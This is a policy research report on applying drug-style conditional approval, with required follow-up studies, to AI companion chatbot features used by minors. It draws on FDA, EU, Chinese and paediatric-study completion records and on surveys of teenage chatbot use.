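# Conditional approval with required follow-up studies for AI companion features used by minors

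## Conditional approval and companion AI: the terms and the question

Conditional approval is permission to market a product on incomplete evidence, with a binding commitment to complete further studies that prove its benefit. Medicines regulators use it when a disease is so grave that patients might die waiting for the ordinary trials to end. The maker can start selling earlier, and patients get a drug that may help them, but the regulator accepts that some drugs approved this way will turn out not to work. If the maker proves the benefit, the regulator changes the conditional approval to full approval, which is called conversion. If the maker fails to prove it, the approval should end, which is called withdrawal, whether the maker gives it up or the regulator orders it.

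A legislator could in principle offer the same bargain to a software company, such as one whose AI chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant to minors (people under 18). Such chatbots reached teenagers without any regulator first asking for studies, and their effects on young users remain in dispute.

### Accelerated approval and its European counterpart

Since 1962 American law has required drug makers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in controlled trials that a drug works before they sell it. This became a problem for people with HIV in the 1980s, because trials that measured deaths took years and most people with the disease did not have that long to live. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review from an American institute that assesses the value of medicines, traces accelerated approval, the American form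 of conditional approval, to that crisis. Activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 to demand faster access, and in 1992 the agency wrote accelerated approval into its regulations. For early HIV drugs it accepted a rise in CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, as a sign that the drug would delay illness and death.

The 1992 regulations set three conditions. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening illness. It must offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatment, such as helping patients who do not respond to the available drugs or cannot tolerate them. And it must affect a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. When Congress later put the pathway into statute, it worded the second condition more loosely, telling the FDA to consider whether alternative treatments were available. After approval, the maker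 must verify the benefit in a confirmatory trial.

A surrogate measure is an early or indirect measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Regulators call that outcome the clinical endpoint, meaning how a patient feels, functions or survives. For example, cholesterol is a surrogate for heart attacks. People take cholesterol-lowering drugs to avoid heart attacks, but these are rare enough in any one year that a trial must follow thousands of patients for a long time to count them. A blood test shows within weeks whether cholesterol has fallen.

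According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, a surrogate must do more than correlate with the clinical outcome; it must predict how that outcome will change after treatment. Yellowed fingers are correlated with lung cancer, for example, but cleaning them does not prevent it. Lower cholesterol has been shown to meet this requirement, so the FDA accepts it for ordinary full approval. Accelerated approval is for surrogates that have not yet been shown to meet it. In trials for some rare diseases, researchers measure how far a patient can walk in six minutes, although studies have not established that the distance explains what later happens to the patient. The regulator judges whether a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit before there is proof, and the confirmatory trial is meant to show when that judgment was wrong.

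The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, and its use spread from HIV to cancer and then to rare diseases. They cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. About half of the approvals had converted to full approval by the end of the period. The pathway was meant to get medicine to dying patients, but small biotechnology companies now also use it to earn revenue sooner and finance drug development. This matters for any attempt to copy the pathway, because a company that is already selling its product has less to gain from finishing the follow-up study.

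The European Union has had its own version, the conditional marketing authorisation, since 2006. The maker must show that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks on the available data, that the maker will probably be able to supply the missing data, that the medicine meets an unmet medical need, and that the benefit of having it now outweighs the risk from the missing data. The authorisation does not depend on a surrogate measure. It lasts one year, and the maker must apply to renew it annually. At each renewal, the European Medicines Agency checks the maker's progress on the required studies. Once the data are complete, the authorisation can become a standard one. An American accelerated approval has no expiry date and lasts until the FDA or the maker ends it.

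### What makes a chatbot a companion

A companion feature is a chatbot function that sustains a personal relationship with the user. Persistent memory carries details from one conversation to the next, so the chatbot can bring up Tuesday's quarrel with a friend on Thursday. A persona gives the software a name, a character and often a voice. Some chatbots produce affectionate messages, from compliments to declarations of love. Some send unprompted messages while the app is closed. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute, describes much the same features and adds constant flattery.

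Researchers often define AI companions by product instead of function. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes them as digital characters designed to form emotional attachments and simulate relationships. That description fits Character.AI, an app on which users invent characters and talk to them, but it fits ChatGPT poorly. Yet ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI all offer companion features, as Brookings points out. Far more teenagers use these general chatbots than companion apps, so a rule that listed companion apps by name would miss most of the conversations it was meant to cover.

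Borderline cases make companion features hard to define. A maths tutor that stores a pupil's weak spots has persistent memory, but it is not a companion. A regulator would have to look at how a product's functions combine, and perhaps at how children use them.

### How many teenagers use them, and for what

The current figures are nearly all American. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, conducted from late September to early October 2025. It found that 64% had used a chatbot and about three in ten used one daily. ChatGPT had been used by 59% and Character.AI by 9%. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 that November, so its share has probably changed.

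Newer figures are higher. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October by an arm of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 77% of teenagers have used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly. Age limits do little to keep younger children from using chatbots. Most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but 36% of the 9-year-olds in the survey had used one.

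Overall AI use is a poor measure of companionship, because most of it is searching, schoolwork and entertainment. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a Common Sense Media survey, Robb and Mann (2025) found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, a widely repeated figure that blurs this difference. Their definition included ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used it as a companion. When they asked what the companions were for, 46% of all respondents chose "as a tool or program", and one third reported social or relational use.

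Three later surveys worded their questions about personal use differently. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used the same Pew sample as Faverio and Sidoti. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) included children as young as 9. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed students in 21 schools and districts that take part in its own programmes, so its sample is large but not national.

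| Survey | Sample and dates | Personal use |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 teenagers aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | 33% any social or relational use; 12% emotional or mental health support; 9% as a friend; 8% romance or flirting |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | 16% casual conversation; 12% emotional support or advice |
| The Jed Foundation | More than 5,500 middle and high school students, October 2025–April 2026 | More than 10% companionship; nearly 60% had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely |
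| Common Sense Media | 1,204 children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Of those who use AI, 40% to practise conversation or social skills; 37% to discuss feelings or personal problems |

Much of the spread comes from the wording. The 37% in the last row is a share of AI users, equal to about 32% of all the children surveyed, and it includes children who have done this only once. About 13% of users, or roughly one in nine of all the children surveyed, discuss feelings with AI at least weekly. So about a tenth of young Americans seem to use chatbots as a friend or a source of emotional support, while about a third have tried talking to one about personal matters. A tenth of Americans aged 13 to 17 is around two million people.

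Less happy children were also more likely than average to turn to a chatbot first. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 5% of all children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before any person, but the share was 16% among those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10.

### What is at stake

The most serious harm at issue is suicide. A family sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to one of its characters. Robb and Mann point to tests in which companion apps readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. Critics also fear that children will become emotionally dependent, and that an always agreeable partner will crowd out friendships that take more effort. But parents and developmental psychologists interviewed by Yu and colleagues saw some value in practicing for real relationships and learning healthy boundaries, as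 long as the conversation suited the child's age. Teenagers mention that companions are always available and don't judge them. A chatbot can also point a child in distress towards help, and 39% of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI told Common Sense Media that one had done so.

Students in the Jed Foundation's survey who turned to AI when distressed reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Kayla Anderson, who led that research, cautions that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects that both happen.

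### The question

A required study is meant to settle this kind of uncertainty. Brookings wants the health model applied to companion chatbots, and contrasts the years of testing that precede a new drug with the near absence of testing for software. But it favours something closer to a ban for minors. Conditional approval would fall between a ban and the disclosure and crisis-response duties that lawmakers have mostly chosen so far. No country appears to run such a scheme for companion AI in general, so the evidence for it has to come from medicines and health apps.

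Accelerated approval is an awkward model for companion AI because it exists for sick patients who may die without a drug, and most teenagers who chat with a persona are not sick. A lonely child may have a real need, but it is hard to say how serious that need must be to justify release on limited evidence. Accelerated approval also requires an advantage over existing treatment, so a companion feature would need something to be compared with. That might be a friend, a school counsellor, or the same chatbot with its memory and affection switched off. The last would be much the easiest to test.

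Finding a surrogate endpoint is harder still. A company could measure loneliness after a month, but no evidence yet links that score to a teenager's friendships or mental health two years later the way cholesterol is linked to heart attacks. What to count is also unsettled. Parents in the study by Yu and colleagues treated a single mention of suicide or a flirtatious line as high risk, while the experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. Single events are simpler to log, so a company with a deadline would be tempted to count those.

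A regulator decides on a drug before the public can buy it, but companion features are already on millions of phones. Companies also revise these features while people use them, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. A provisional licensing scheme would have to cover existing products and specify how much a feature may change before the evidence about it no longer applies.

Could a provisional licence with required studies work for features like these? It would need a reliable early measure and a follow-up study, the counterpart of the confirmatory trial, that a company could finish soon enough to be useful. It would also need a regulator with the legal power to switch a feature off and the willingness to do so while teenagers were still attached to it.

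## How often drug makers finish the studies they promised

American drug makers have kept most of their accelerated approvals by eventually proving a benefit, although many took longer than they had agreed to. The same records give a success rate of 50% or 81%, depending on how one counts the approvals still awaiting an answer.

### The American totals

In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who worked for the drug maker Amgen, tracked the 278 accelerated approvals from that period. They counted each approved use of a drug separately, so a cancer drug with accelerated approval for three kinds of tumour appears three times. By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted 139 (50%) to full approval and 32 (12%) had been withdrawn. The other 107 (38%) were pending because the trial was unfinished or the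 FDA had yet to review it. The median time to conversion was 3.2 years.

*Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ronnebaum, gives a later count, which runs to December 2025. Ronnebaum found that makers had verified the benefit in 60% of cases, while 26% were pending and 14% had ended in withdrawal. The abstract excludes vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies, and it gives percentages without the total number of cases.

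Cancer drugs now account for most accelerated approvals, and their record is slightly worse. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) followed 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were pending.

| Source and period of approval | Approvals | Converted | Pending | Withdrawn | Converted, pending cases left out |
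|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beakes-Read and colleagues, 1992–2001 | 52 | 44 | 2 | 6 | 88% |
| Same, 2002–2011 | 59 | 44 | 3 | 12 | 79% |
| Same, 2012–2021 | 167 | 51 | 102 | 14 | 78% |
| Same, all years | 278 | 139 | 107 | 32 | 81% |
| Ronnebaum, 1992–2025 | Not given | 60% | 26% | 14% | 81% |
| Tibau and colleagues, cancer only, 1992–2022 | 166 | 102 | 34 | 30 | 77% |

Although a trial that is still running has not failed, leaving out the pending cases probably makes the programme look more successful than it is, because failures take longer to come to light than successes. In the cancer cohort, the median time to conversion was 3.1 years and the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years. Among approvals from the programme's first decade, the median time to withdrawal was more than ten years. Pending cases are therefore probably more likely to end in withdrawal than cases already resolved.

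Nearly all of the oldest approvals have closed, so they offer a check. Makers converted 85% of the 52 approvals from the first decade to full approval, and 75% of the 59 from the second. Most of the first decade's approvals were for infections such as HIV. If a legislator copied the scheme and got similar results, about one product in five would fail after people had been using it for years.

### How many trials are late

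*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covered the same 278 approvals. In May 2022, 104 of them had unfinished confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

According to BioPharma Dive, an industry news site, the FDA granted 70 of the 278 approvals in 2020 and 2021, so many of the 104 had had little time to miss a deadline. The 34% covers only unfinished trials, so it leaves out those that finished late.

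Beakes-Read and colleagues at Amgen judged drug makers much more favorably from almost the same records. They excluded approvals less than 3.2 years old, which left 30 pending cases, and classed 22 of those as on time. But 12 of the 22 were on time only because the FDA had agreed to move the deadline. Of the other eight pending cases, five were what the FDA's cancer office calls "dangling" approvals, where the required trial has not confirmed a benefit and the drug is still on sale. Three were "delinquent", meaning that the maker had missed even the revised dates. The team described the problem cases as outliers and warned Congress against legislating based on them.

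So a trial can be years late by the inspector general's measure but on time by the company's. The public often cannot tell which, because the FDA does not routinely post revised due dates. Beakes-Read and colleagues recommend that it post them, along with the reason for each change. This requirement would be easy to include in a law on companion features from the start.

### Why trials run late

Confirmatory trials are usually larger than the trials that led to approval. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* looked at 32 indications approved from 2009 to 2018. The median trial behind the initial approval had 164 patients, and the median confirmatory trial had 520.

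Trial patients become harder to find once the drug is on the market. In a randomised trial, a patient has perhaps an even chance of getting the new drug rather than the older treatment or a placebo. A patient whose doctor can prescribe the drug has little reason to enrol. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that enrolment typically declines after a therapy becomes commercially available, and that drug makers mostly welcomed rules to start trials earlier because recruitment is easier before approval. The problem is acute for companion features because a teenager assigned to a chatbot without memory or a persona can open another app the same evening.

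Some delays are nobody's fault. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow up trials lag* lists two common causes from the inspector general's report: advances in the standard of care, and changes in who owns a drug application. When a better treatment arrives midway through a trial, doctors become unwilling to put patients in a control group that gets the old one. Beakes-Read and colleagues traced three of the twelve revised deadlines they studied to the COVID-19 pandemic. Four more were for cancer trials in which patients' disease was getting worse more slowly than expected, which delays the results because such trials end when a set number of patients have deteriorated.

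Drug makers have a financial reason not to finish these studies, because a negative result could end the revenue they already earn from the drug. The inspector general estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs that account for the 35 overdue approvals. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, who studied the timing of confirmatory trials, wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays", as quoted by HCPLive.

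It is harder to show whether companies delay these studies on purpose. Tibau and colleagues found that cancer drugs that went on to show a survival gain converted to regular approval in a median of 2.15 years, against 3.70 for those that did not. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning at approval took 4.61 years, against 2.90 for the rest. Companies have a motive to delay if they suspect their drug is mediocre, which could explain why weaker drugs took longer. But a small effect also takes more patients and more time to detect.

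Commercial interest can also speed up a trial. Anbil (2026) reports in *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* that by February 2024 Merck had converted 14 of the 18 accelerated approvals for its cancer drug Keytruda to full approval. The median time was 2.6 years, about six months faster than the industry, which Anbil credits to Merck's investment in its trials.

Anbil also cites an academic analysis in which the FDA's experience in a field was the strongest predictor of timely, well-designed confirmatory trials. Delays were worse in newer areas such as degenerative brain disease, where regulators were less sure what to measure. No regulator has experience with trials of AI companions, so the first companion studies would probably be delayed longer than the drug averages suggest.

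### Whether an early start makes the difference

The most useful finding for anyone designing a new scheme is that cancer drugs converted from accelerated to regular approval in about half the time when a confirmatory trial was already under way at accelerated approval. Among the 102 indications that converted, the median time to conversion was 2.78 years for the 81 with a trial under way and 5.59 years for the 21 without one. The gap was similar when Tibau and colleagues added the withdrawn drugs, with medians of 2.98 and 5.98 years.

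Part of the gap is there because completion time is counted from approval, so a trial that began two years before approval has a two-year lead even if it runs no faster than any other. The lead still matters because the public's exposure to an unproven product also starts at approval, and an early trial shortens it.

The gap could have other explanations. The researchers did not adjust for differences between the two groups of drugs. A company with a promising drug and plenty of money will tend both to start its trial early and to finish it quickly, so the money or the drug's promise may explain the gap. The comparison also leaves out the 34 pending approvals, so it includes a recent approval only if that approval closed quickly. If early trials have become more common over the years, as the FDA has encouraged since 2014, this omission would exaggerate the gap.

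A companion paper from the same group, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025), examined 133 closed cases, 31 of which were withdrawals. Together, the two papers imply that 19 of the 100 drugs with a trial running at approval ended in withdrawal, against 12 of the 33 without one. Drugs with early trials still had lower odds of withdrawal after adjustment, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Other features predicted withdrawal better, including low clinical benefit in the early data, which was associated with more than four times the odds of withdrawal.

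Starting a trial early cannot make a drug work, so if early starters succeed more often, it must be because better drugs or better companies start early. That selection would also explain some of the difference in speed.

Among failed drugs, the median time to withdrawal was 3.81 years when a follow-up trial was already running at approval and 7.31 years when none was. A drug's quality can hardly explain why its failure was discovered sooner. The samples are small, the ranges overlap, and the FDA was slower to pursue withdrawals in the programme's early years. Still, an early start probably shortens the wait for an answer, good or bad, though perhaps by less than the 2.8 years in the headline comparison.

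### The 2022 reform

Congress acted on this evidence in December 2022 by passing the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). According to *New Draft Guidance From FDA*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, some makers had not settled a trial protocol or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval.

The FDA already had a remedy on paper. As FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) points out, the original regulations let the agency withdraw a drug if its maker failed to pursue the trial with "due diligence". What the agency lacked was a quick procedure and a firm hold on the company before approval, when the company still needs something from it. FDORA addressed both:

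- The FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set period afterwards.
- Makers must report on the trial's progress every 180 days, where they used to report once a year.
- The FDA can use an expedited procedure to withdraw an approval.
- A new council within the agency oversees the pathway.

The requirement to start follow-up trials early is weaker than it sounds. AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the law lets the FDA impose it "as appropriate", and that the agency had already begun, without explicit authority, to require certain companies to have trials under way.

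According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the FDA's December 2024 draft guidance commits the agency to setting the terms of the follow-up study no later than the day of approval, possibly including enrolment targets and other milestones. The FDA also said in the draft that it would not consider accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible. The same principle would apply to companion features with little change, since there would be no basis for releasing a feature provisionally if nobody could design a study to settle whether it helps or harms.

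A second draft, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, followed in January 2025. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the FDA will treat a trial as under way if it has a target completion date consistent with diligent conduct, shows progress towards that date and has begun to enrol patients. The agency would also consider how approval itself will affect enrolment and retention. Anbil quotes the FDA as saying that if it has required a trial to be under way and it is not, the agency does not intend to grant approval until the company fixes this. In some cases it may want enrolment to be complete. Neither document is binding yet, and in May 2026 Anbil reported that the FDA had still not published a final version of the framework.

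The case of elamipretide shows how much room "as appropriate" leaves. The drug treats Barth syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects fewer than 150 living Americans. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that its maker, Stealth BioTherapeutics, had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it could not start the trial beforehand. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025 and gave the company until early 2026 to begin enrolment. Small AI companies would also argue that they need approval to fund their studies, and for some of them this would be true.

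### Whether the reform works

Several trends appear favorable. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer indications fell from 4.3 years for 1992–2013 to 2.3 years for 2014–2024, while the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 to 3.2 years. They also count six withdrawals of cancer indications between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since.

Most of this improvement began before FDORA. The FDA's cancer office started a systematic review of its unconfirmed approvals in 2021. Beakes-Read and colleagues describe an April 2021 advisory committee meeting on six dangling approvals, after which makers gave up four. The inspector general found that half of all withdrawals in the programme's history came between January 2021 and the 2022 report, which was published before Congress passed the law. Public scrutiny and a determined office seem to have achieved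 a good deal with the FDA's old powers. The reported gains in speed are also biased, as described above, because the slow cases from recent years are still open and not yet counted.

The FDA has rarely used the new procedure. The one contested withdrawal under it took seven months from the FDA's proposal, compared with 11 and 30 months in two earlier disputes. Ronnebaum found that drug makers requested the withdrawal themselves in 92% of cases.

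It is too soon to judge the requirement to start trials early. Ronnebaum reports that makers of drugs approved from 2021 to 2025 expect to complete their trials a median of 47 months after approval. A drug the FDA approved in early 2023, just after the reform, would reach that point around the start of 2027.

HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) found problems with 3 of the 24 drugs it reviewed. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Two are now off the market, and the trial for the third is late.

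### Europe's annual renewals

The record does not show that Europe's annual renewals bring faster answers. *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) on the scheme's first ten years, covers 30 authorisations from 2006 to June 2016. Eleven had become standard authorisations, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. Regulators had not revoked or suspended any.

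Use of conditional authorisation has grown quickly. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* reports 89 by the end of 2023, 42 of them in the preceding four years.

Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues (2026) studied the most recent cohort in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)*, following 26 cancer medicines until March 2025. Ten had converted to full approval, 14 were still conditional and two had left the market, one of them after the EMA recommended against renewal. Excluding the 14 pending cases, 10 of 12 (83%) converted, which is close to the American figure, but the sample is tiny.

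Four of the 14 conditional medicines on the list were past the latest due date for their required studies, though some of those studies may have been finished and awaiting review.

In this cohort, the ten medicines that converted took a median of about 2.6 years, but leaving out unresolved cases can make the wait look much shorter. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes open cases as unresolved so far, and got a median of 4.46 years to conversion or withdrawal. The American medians of 3.1 and 3.2 years also cover only conversions, so the typical American wait is probably longer. Even three years is a long time for a companion feature, since a child who started using one at 13 would be 16 before its conditional approval was resolved.

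*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared the European and American systems using cancer drugs with follow-up obligations as of December 2018. Half of the European approvals had met all their obligations, but only one had done so on time, and every open obligation was behind schedule. The median delay was ten months in Europe and zero in the United States. The American figure includes five cases in which the FDA had released the maker from an obligation and recorded it as fulfilled on time. Companies in Europe have generally been able to count on annual renewal of their approvals.

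### China's low overdue rate

China's scheme is newer than the American one and, on paper, has a much smaller share of overdue trials. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers cancer drugs that won early approval in China or the United States based on trials without a control group. At the end of August 2025, 4 of China's 78 pending approvals (5%) had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials, compared with 18 of 67 (27%) in the United States.

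| Outcome by August 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 161 | 105 |
| Converted | 71 | 25 |
| Pending | 67 | 78 |
| Withdrawn | 23 | 2 |
| Pending and past the deadline | 18 | 4 |

Much of the difference is due to how recent the approvals are. The number of conditional approvals in China rose from 2020 to 2022, and most drug makers have three to five years to finish the required studies. A drug approved in 2022 with a five-year deadline cannot be overdue before 2027.

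China's approval conditions are also easier to satisfy. Du and colleagues could read the conditions for 69 of the 105 approvals, and in 67 of those the regulator had not specified what the confirmatory trial should measure. American regulators named an outcome in about three quarters of cases. China often approves a drug after the United States does. For the 38 indications with early approval in both countries, the average lag was three years, by which time a company may already have evidence from abroad. Early approvals converted to full approval faster in China, in a median of 2.3 years compared with 2.9 in the United States, but this may reflect the existing evidence more than better enforcement.

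A regulator of companion features could produce an equally good overdue rate by setting vague study requirements with distant deadlines.

### Finished trials without proof of benefit

Even a trial finished on time may not answer the question that patients care about. Tibau and colleagues counted 102 converted cancer indications, of which only 34 had a confirmatory trial that showed longer survival. Thirty-five of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. More than half of the conversions relied on another surrogate measure, such as the time before a tumour starts to grow again. The researchers could score 98 of the trials on a European scale of clinical benefit, and 23 of those rated low.

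These figures need careful reading, partly because a trial can miss a real survival gain if patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their disease worsens, as Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain. Ethics often requires letting them switch. Cancer regulators also accept surrogates well beyond accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study that found most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogates and with no accelerated stage.

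Regulators often did not require strong evidence from follow-up studies. Of the 161 American approvals that Du and colleagues studied, the FDA required overall survival as the outcome for 39. It accepted the time before the disease progressed for 45 and the tumour response rate for 31. European requirements were no stricter. *The Role of Regulator-Imposed Post-Approval Studies in Health Technology Assessments* examined 36 medicines with conditional authorisations from 2006 to 2018, of which 19 had converted to standard authorisation, and found that only nine had any follow-up requirement with a clinical main outcome. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, reports that 28 of the 77 trials the EMA required for its first 30 conditional medicines had no comparison group.

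A law on AI companions could go wrong in the same way if it let a company get provisional release based on a one-month loneliness score and full approval based on the same score at six months. The company would meet its deadline without showing any lasting benefit.

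## Required studies in children and provisional listing of health apps

American drug makers eventually confirm most of their accelerated approvals. They have a worse record on required studies in children, and until recently the FDA had little power to make them move faster. Germany gets results sooner for health apps, which doctors can prescribe at insurers' expense while the maker gathers evidence of benefit. The American scheme for studies in children and the German scheme for health apps are the closest precedents for companion features used by minors.

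### Approval for adults first, the children's study later

The Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA), which Congress passed in 2003, lets the FDA require drug makers to study their products in children. *The Dark Side of PREA* (Karst, 2026) traces the law to a 1998 FDA rule with the same purpose. A federal court struck down that rule in 2002 because the FDA had exceeded its authority, and Congress then gave the agency that authority through PREA.

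A company must do a paediatric study if it applies to sell a drug with a new active ingredient, or if it seeks approval for a new use, dosage form, dosing schedule or route of administration. Drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt, and the FDA can waive the study if it would be impractical, for example because children do not get the disease.

Drug makers rarely have the paediatric evidence ready when they have the adult evidence. The law therefore allows deferral, in which the FDA approves the drug for adults and sets a later deadline for the study in children. *Study finds a majority of new drug approvals subject to PREA requirements* (Craven, 2024) describes an analysis by Ian Liu and colleagues of 323 new drugs approved from 2015 to 2021. Only 129 of them needed paediatric studies, because the rest had an exemption or a waiver. Makers had finished the studies before approval for 32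 of the 129 and still owed a total of 256 studies for the other 97.

A drug with deferred pediatric studies has full approval for adults, based on complete adult evidence, but lacks the evidence for children. Doctors may still prescribe it to children (off-label use), often by extrapolating from adult data. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci et al., 2025) links off-label use to more side effects and to ineffective or wrong doses. A general-purpose chatbot is in much the same position, because its maker designs it mainly for adults and teenagers also use it, but no one has done the study on teenagers. Unlike the drug, though, the chatbot is available to them without a doctor's prescription.

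### How many of the studies arrive

Three counts of the American record differ largely because the researchers waited for different lengths of time.

| Drugs approved | Required studies followed | Median follow-up | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2014 | 222 | 6.8 years | 33.8% |
| 2015–2021 | 256 | 5.6 years | 28% |
| 2011–2023, only studies due by the end of 2024 | 222 | 9.1 years | 55% |

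The 2007–2014 count also covers new uses of older drugs. In the 2015–2021 group, 53% of the required studies were still under way when Liu and colleagues checked, and the FDA had released makers from another 17%. The FDA releases makers when it decides that a study is no longer feasible or would no longer be useful to doctors.

The 55% comes from McGonigle and colleagues, who excluded discontinued drugs. They estimated that makers had completed 59.5% of the studies ten years after approval, whereas the original timetables called for 92%. Makers met the original deadline for only 24% of the studies. The FDA had moved the deadline for 57%, by an average of 2.9 years. Five years after approval, the completion rate was 25%, against 27% for the 2007–2014 drugs measured the same way, so the programme does not seem to have become faster.

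Congress wanted these studies so that doctors would find information about children in a drug's label, its official prescribing information. Ten years after approval, 52.8% of the drugs had any such information added to their labels, although makers should by then have finished every required study for 90.4% of the drugs.

Label additions approving a drug for children took an average of 5.7 years, while those stating that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3 years. The second average is uncertain because only seven labels included such findings, but cancer drugs show the same pattern, with withdrawals taking longer than conversions.

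Completion rates also varied by type of study. Makers completed 71% of the studies that measured how a child's body absorbs and clears a drug, but only 47% of those that tested whether the drug worked. They completed 40% of studies of nervous system drugs and 64% of studies of drugs for infections. A study of companion features would have to measure whether teenagers' friendships and mental health improve or get worse, which is closer to the kinds of study that makers completed less often.

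The FDA's own figures are higher. *Pediatric Study Progress* counts 822 deferred studies that were due by the end of 2024, of which makers completed 481 (59%) on time. This count goes back to 2007, covers every type of application and leaves out studies that the FDA cancelled before they were due. If the agency measures against extended deadlines, that would explain much of the remaining difference from the 24% that McGonigle and colleagues found.

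European law also requires paediatric studies, and the results are similar. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* covers medicines that the EU authorised for adults between 2010 and 2014. After a median of seven years, companies had completed 38% of the required studies. Studies planned for completion after the adult authorisation were 89% less likely to be complete. Some of that gap probably arose because studies with later due dates had less time to finish. But the gap also fits the American evidence that confirmatory trials finish sooner when they start before approval.

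### Why the studies slip

The American paediatric studies were planned to last 5.6 years on average, and 6.5 years for those testing whether the drug worked, compared with two to three years for studies in adults.

McGonigle and colleagues list several practical obstacles to studies in children. Few children have any given disease, and those who do differ widely in age and size. Researchers need the parents' consent and usually the child's own agreement, and they must justify giving some children the comparison treatment. Families, like adult patients, are slow to join a study once the drug is on sale. Several companies may be looking for the same few patients, and the FDA does not rank its requirements to prevent this.

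Most of these obstacles would be smaller for companion features. Millions of teenagers use them, and a company can recruit participants through the app. Consent would still be hard to get, because a study of lonely or distressed teenagers needs parents to agree, and some of those teenagers may not want their parents to know they confide in a chatbot.

Karst points out that paediatric studies are expensive and can make a profitable drug unprofitable, yet the maker must carry them out however badly the drug sells. A separate American law gives companies six months of extra market exclusivity for doing paediatric studies at the FDA's request. A chatbot company has no comparable monopoly to extend, so legislators would have to offer another reward or rely on penalties.

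Outsiders can seldom tell which reason applies in a given case. The FDA grants about 70% of requests for more time, but the explanations on its public tracking sheet can be as vague as "delays involving study participants, sites, and/or management". The agency also drops some requirements without any explanation. In 2015 it approved rolapitant, a drug against nausea from chemotherapy, for adults and required two paediatric studies. It modified those requirements in 2019 and dropped them in 2020, and McGonigle and colleagues could find no stated reason.

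### What the FDA can do about a late study

When a paediatric study is overdue, the FDA usually sends the company a noncompliance letter. The company has 45 days to reply, and the agency then publishes the letter and the reply. The FDA tracks each study and often knows years before the final deadline that a study is in trouble, but it cannot send the letter until the company has missed that deadline.

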